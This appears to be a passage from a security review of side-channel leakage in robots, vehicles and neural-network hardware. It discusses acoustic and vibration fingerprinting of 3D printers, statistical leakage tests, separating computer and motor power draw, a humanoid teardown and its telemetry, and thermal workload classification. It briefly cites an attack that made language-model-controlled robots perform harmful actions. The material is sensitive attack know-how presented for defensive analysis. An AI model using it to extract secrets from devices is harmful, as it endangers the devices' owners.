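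The experiment doesn't show how much noise cancellation helped, because users can't switch it off on these printers to make a comparison recording. During printing, sound at the motors' resonant frequencies was only 4.92 decibels louder than in the background recordings, after adjustment for sound at higher frequencies. The researchers treat this as direct evidence that the cancellation was working, but a naturally quiet printer might produce the same result.

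Noise cancellation targets airborne sound, but the printers' vibration still carried information about the objects. To test vibration without the effect of print duration, the researchers used only objects with long print times and cut each recording to 543 seconds. Vibration then identified the object 45.83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the same group, duration alone was right 95.83% of the time, and adding vibration lowered this to 79.17%, so an attacker who can time the whole print gains nothing from vibration in this test.

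The accuracy of the vibration attack also depended on the printer. Across all 12 objects, it was 36.11% on one printer model and 13.89% on the other, which is too close to chance to show a leak. A classifier trained on one printer did no better than chance on the other. Recordings from a phone worked about as well as those from an attached accelerometer, but the data set doesn't record where either device was placed.

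Print duration was a strong clue partly because the longest print took 96 times as long as the shortest. Duration would be much less useful in a workshop that makes parts of similar size. Even there, quieter motors would not hide when a job starts and stops. To hide those times, the owner would have to add random delays between jobs or run dummy prints, which would reduce the printer's output. A robot whose tasks take noticeably different times would have the same problem.

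### Testing whether a defence works

*ModuloNET* passed the standard t-test with a million traces in each group. By the formula for n, the test would usually detect a difference between the two groups' averages larger than about 0.6% of the noise's standard deviation. An attacker with 20 million traces, as in the longest *BarraCUDA* recording, could detect a difference about a third of that size.

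Masking can also leave a leak that doesn't change the average power reading. Suppose a chip handles both shares of a masked bit at once and its power rises with the number of 1s. If the secret bit is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the chip handles either no 1s or two. If the secret bit is 1, one share is 0 and the other is 1, so the chip always handles a single 1. The average number of 1s is one in both cases, but the power readings are more spread out when the secret bit is 0.

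The Anderson–Darling test, which Mikulec and colleagues adapted for neural networks in 2026, can detect this kind of difference. It puts all the readings from both groups in order and checks whether the groups are evenly mixed from the lowest reading to the highest. For two groups of n readings, the statistic is

A² = (1/n²) × Σ (2nMᵢ − ni)² / (i(2n − i))

The sum runs from i = 1 to 2n − 1, and Mᵢ is how many of the lowest i readings come from the first group. If the groups are evenly mixed, Mᵢ stays close to i/2 and each term is small.

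Suppose noise turns four readings for a secret 1 into 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and four readings for a secret 0 into −0.1, 0.1, 1.9 and 2.1. Both groups average 1, so t is exactly 0. Sorted from lowest to highest, the first two readings come from secret 0, the next four from secret 1 and the last two from secret 0, which gives an A² of about 1.09. A device that doesn't leak has an average A² of about 1, so eight readings are too few to show a leak. But with more readings in the same pattern, A² grows while t stays at 0. A² would pass Mikulec and colleagues' threshold of 11.18 at about 45 readings per group.

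They tested a network protected by shuffling, not masking, in four configurations, including the one in which only the new test found a leak. From about 20,000 traces per group onwards, A² stayed above its threshold in all four, while t generally stayed close to its own. If the points in each trace were independent, chance would produce a crossing in all four about 7% of the time. But A² also rose further above its threshold as they added traces, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

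Shuffling may have missed a leak at the end of the calculation. Of the two points that helped to recover a weight's exponent, one was in the first 0.1% of the calculation and the other in the last 0.2%. Shuffling changes the order of the additions but not their total, apart from small rounding differences, so the later point may come from the total or the ReLU that follows. If so, shuffling the multiplications more thoroughly would not remove it.

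## How much has been shown on complete robots and vehicles

Most experiments so far have measured either the motors or the computer. Pu and colleagues measured three complete industrial arms, and Shah and colleagues measured a desktop arm, but in both cases the signal came from the motors and revealed movement. The researchers who recovered network designs, weights or generated words worked on boards and graphics cards with no motors attached. In a working robot, the computer and motors share a battery and often a case, so an observer interested in the computer has to separate its signal from that of the motors.

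### Computer and motors on one battery

The computer can use a large share of a robot's energy. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites one report in which the computer took over 50% of a four-legged robot's power, and another in which running a language model used most of the energy in a set-up with an NVIDIA graphics processor and a Franka robot arm. The paper's own results come from simulating a chip that saves energy by running at a lower voltage, not from measuring either robot. It estimates that cutting the chip's energy use by roughly a third would lengthen a robot's battery life by 15% to 30%. If the saving is 35%, this implies that the computer uses between 37% and 66% of the robot's energy.

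Even when the computer uses a large share of the battery's power, an observer can learn about the computation only if the computer's power draw varies and the motors don't hide the variation. A steady draw of 100 watts reveals nothing about what the computer is doing.

As an invented example, suppose a computer on a 48-volt battery switches between two levels of activity 10 watts apart. The battery current then changes by 10/48, or about 0.2 amperes. Motors that accelerate an arm or a leg can easily change it by several amperes. This table uses the formula for the number of traces needed to reach a t-value of 4.5 to show how much the motors matter. Its standard deviations are also invented.

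| What the motors are doing | Standard deviation of the current | Readings needed at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Moving quickly | 3 amperes | 8,400 |
| Moving gently | 1 ampere | 930 |
| Holding still | 0.1 amperes | about 10 |

The formula assumes independent readings, but motor current changes little over a fraction of a second. If readings must be half a second apart to be independent, collecting the 8,400 readings takes 70 minutes at each level, however fast the meter samples.

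An observer can detect the computer's activity more easily if it repeats at its own steady rate. A vision program that handles 30 camera frames a second may make the current rise and fall 30 times a second, and a narrow filter can keep that frequency and discard the rest. Suppose the variation from the fast-moving motors is spread evenly from 0 to 50 Hz, and the computer is busy for half of each frame. A 10-second recording can separate frequencies about 0.1 Hz apart, and in a band that narrow the motors' variance is still about twice the computer's. A 100-second recording allows a band a tenth as wide, in which the computer's variance is about five times the motors'. The filter fails if the frame rate drifts out of the band or a joint vibrates near 30 Hz. Even when it works, the observer learns only the frame rate, not what the camera saw.

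Averaging can't remove disturbances that repeat in step with the computation, and those from a robot's motors often do, because the computer controls them. When the vision software finds an obstacle, the robot brakes, and averaging recordings of a hundred such moments strengthens the braking signal along with the computer's. A classifier trained on these recordings could detect "obstacle found" very accurately just by recognising the braking. That would be enough for someone who wants to know what the robot is doing, but it wouldn't show that the network itself leaks.

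Someone with the robot's joint readings could instead calculate the motors' share of the power, much as Pu and colleagues did, and subtract it. The calculation would have to be very accurate, because if the motors are using 500 watts, a 2% error is as large as the entire 10-watt swing in the computer's power use.

It is probably easier to wait until the robot stands still, or to measure the computer's own supply lead. An electric car's drive motor can draw hundreds of amperes, for instance, but its computers normally run from a separate low-voltage supply. An observer who could reach that supply could avoid most of the problem by putting a current clamp on it.

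### Opening a humanoid

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 43 degrees of freedom, done for the robot-security firm Alias Robotics. The teardown gives some idea of what an observer with physical access would find. The main board sits behind a cover on the chest and holds the processor (a Rockchip RK3588 with eight Arm cores), the memory, the power-distribution circuits, and the transistors that switch the motor current. Plug-in connectors link the board to the rest of the robot.

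Mayoral-Vilches says that an attacker could attach a malicious device to those connectors, and that the unshielded chips might allow side-channel attacks, but he measures no emissions in the teardown. The layout could also hinder an attacker, because a probe above the processor would sit within centimetres of the motor electronics.

An attacker who owns a G1 could avoid that interference by hanging the robot in a support harness and leaving the motors idle. The method Alhalawani and colleagues used to recognise 50 keywords on a Raspberry Pi 5 would be a natural one to try, since four of the RK3588's cores use the same Arm design as the Pi's. The attacker would need new training traces because the rest of the chip and the board are different. Success wouldn't show that the attack works while the robot walks, because a robot hanging with its motors idle is close to a board on a bench.

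### What the robot transmits

Mayoral-Vilches also examined data that the G1 sends to the manufacturer's servers, capturing it just before the robot's software encrypted it. One message from September 2025 contained the battery's cell voltages, current, temperature and charge, the positions and temperatures of the motors, and the robot's tilt. It also listed the programs running on the robot and the load on its processor cores. The robot is set to send such a report every 300 seconds.

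Somebody wrote software to collect and send these readings, even if the owner never agreed to it, so this is not a side channel. Anyone who can read the messages gets the processor's load directly and has little need for a side channel.

The battery message shows a current of −1,327, with no unit. If the unit is milliamperes, the robot was drawing about 64 watts at 48 volts, and the 10-watt swing in the example would be about a sixth of the total. However, one reading every five minutes is too infrequent to follow that swing.

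The evidence that the robot transmits sound and pictures is indirect. Mayoral-Vilches's abstract lists audio and visual data among its transmissions, and *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes the traffic as "multi-modal". But the printed message contains neither audio nor video, and the two servers received only about 215,000 bytes during a ten-minute capture. That is under 3 kilobits per second, far too little for continuous video. Mayoral-Vilches does show that the microphones and camera feed data streams inside the robot, and the robot has other network connections that could carry them, but this is weaker evidence than an intercepted recording. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a page from CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University, describes what the messages "allegedly" contain.

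### A test for cars, run on a workstation

In a self-driving car, the observer might be an entertainment app or update program that shares a computer with the driving software. With such observers in mind, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) review 13 works on heat and related signals in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* and rate their relevance to vehicles. They rate only three as directly relevant, and these are about fooling thermal cameras with heat sources or hot and cold patches, not about leakage. Of the ten works on leakage, they rate eight as relevant by analogy, including *Hot Pixels*, *DeepTheft* and *BarraCUDA*, and two as merely plausible.

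They also ran their own experiment, on a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor and a recent NVIDIA graphics card. The operating system blocked an ordinary program from reading Intel's energy counter, which *PLATYPUS* and *DeepTheft* had used. The program could still read the processor's temperature and clock speed, and the graphics card's temperature, power and clock speed.

The workstation ran one of eight workloads at a time. Four used the main processor (idling, matrix multiplication, a Fourier transform and hashing), and four were image-recognition networks on the graphics card. Aaryan and Zhou recorded 192 windows of 25 seconds each, at ten readings a second, and trained a random forest to identify the workload. It was right 95.8% of the time, so the other readings still leaked plenty of information with the energy counter locked.

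They then withheld some of those readings from the classifier or made them less precise. The F1 scores below are averaged over the eight workloads, and guessing would score about 0.125.

| Readings given to the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All available readings | 0.958 |
| All, with random errors of about 5°C added to the temperatures | 0.953 |
| All except the graphics card's power | 0.842 |
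| All except the graphics card's power, with temperatures rounded to 2°C and one reading a second | 0.822 |
| Processor clock speed only | 0.787 |
| Temperature only | 0.726 |
| Graphics card's power only | 0.709 |

Blurring the temperatures had little effect because the classifier could use clock speed and power instead. Removing the graphics card's power readings had a larger effect, but the workload was still easy to identify. Aaryan and Zhou removed these readings from the classifier's data without changing the operating system's permissions, so they didn't test how an operating system would enforce such a restriction.

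The 95.8% was measured with nothing else running on the machine, and some of the workloads were easy to tell apart, such as an idle processor and one multiplying matrices. A second test, which used only the four image networks, is more relevant to a car, whose computer would usually be doing several things at once. The F1 score was 0.958 when each network ran alone, 0.829 with another job on the main processor, and 0.582 with another job on the graphics card. Guessing would score about 0.25. The 0.582 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.76. Aaryan and Zhou don't say whether they retrained the classifier with the second job running, which might have recovered some of the accuracy.

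Restricting access to every sensor reading might not be enough to prevent leaks. Aaryan and Zhou describe *ThermalScope*, an attack that times the interrupts a processor raises when its temperature crosses a threshold. It identified neural network architectures with over 90% accuracy. A car's computer can't simply switch these interrupts off, because they help protect it from overheating.

None of this shows that an app could learn what a car's sensors detect. Aaryan and Zhou tested no vehicle hardware, and they write that links between perception activity and observable load "remain hypotheses" until someone tests them from end to end. A good reason to doubt these links is that a typical image network performs the same number of multiplications for an empty road as for a crowded one. Later steps, such as tracking each pedestrian, may take longer when there are more people, but they could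 be a small part of the total load. An end-to-end test would have to vary the scene, keep the software the same and check whether the readings changed.

### Robots run by foundation models

Robots increasingly rely on foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data. Some use a language model to plan, and others use a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements.

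Security research on these robots has concentrated on making them misbehave. In *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 96 papers from 290 candidates and classified them by where in the system each risk begins. One of their opening examples is an attack that made robots controlled by language models, including a four-legged Unitree Go2, carry out harmful actions. They say that earlier reviews gave privacy much less attention than attacks and defences. Their scheme records how much of a component's workings the attacker can see, but has no separate entry for how close he is to the robot, which matters a great deal for physical emissions.

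*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety in robots and other machines that act on what they learn. Its discussion of chip security has one sentence on side channels, which is about encryption keys. The survey covers power, heat and vibration in more detail as ways to detect faults or tampering.

None of the emission experiments described so far used a robot run by a vision-language-action model. Xie and colleagues report that OpenVLA, a published model of this kind with about 6.9 billion parameters, typically takes in 617 tokens of image and instruction and returns seven tokens that specify the next action. Its trace should therefore contain one long burst for the input followed by six short ones, and this pattern should repeat for every action. Counting the tokens would reveal little, because the number hardly changes.

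Robots that separate planning from control might reveal more through timing. In a system that Xie and colleagues tested in the video game Minecraft, each call to the planner takes about 5.3 trillion operations and each controller step about 0.1 trillion. At 30 steps a second, one plan takes as much computation as 1.7 seconds of control. An observer might be able to detect when such a robot makes a new plan, although a real robot's motors would often change their activity at about the same time.

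A moving robot would also make it easier to collect training data for a profiled attack. Each burst of computation leads to a movement, so an attacker could label the traces by filming the robot, without access to its software. But those labels would describe only the action, which anyone watching would see a moment later, and not the instruction or the camera image, which are more valuable secrets. To test whether a trace reveals the instruction, researchers could give the robot several instructions that begin with the same movement and check whether an observer can tell them apart from the traces before the movements differ.
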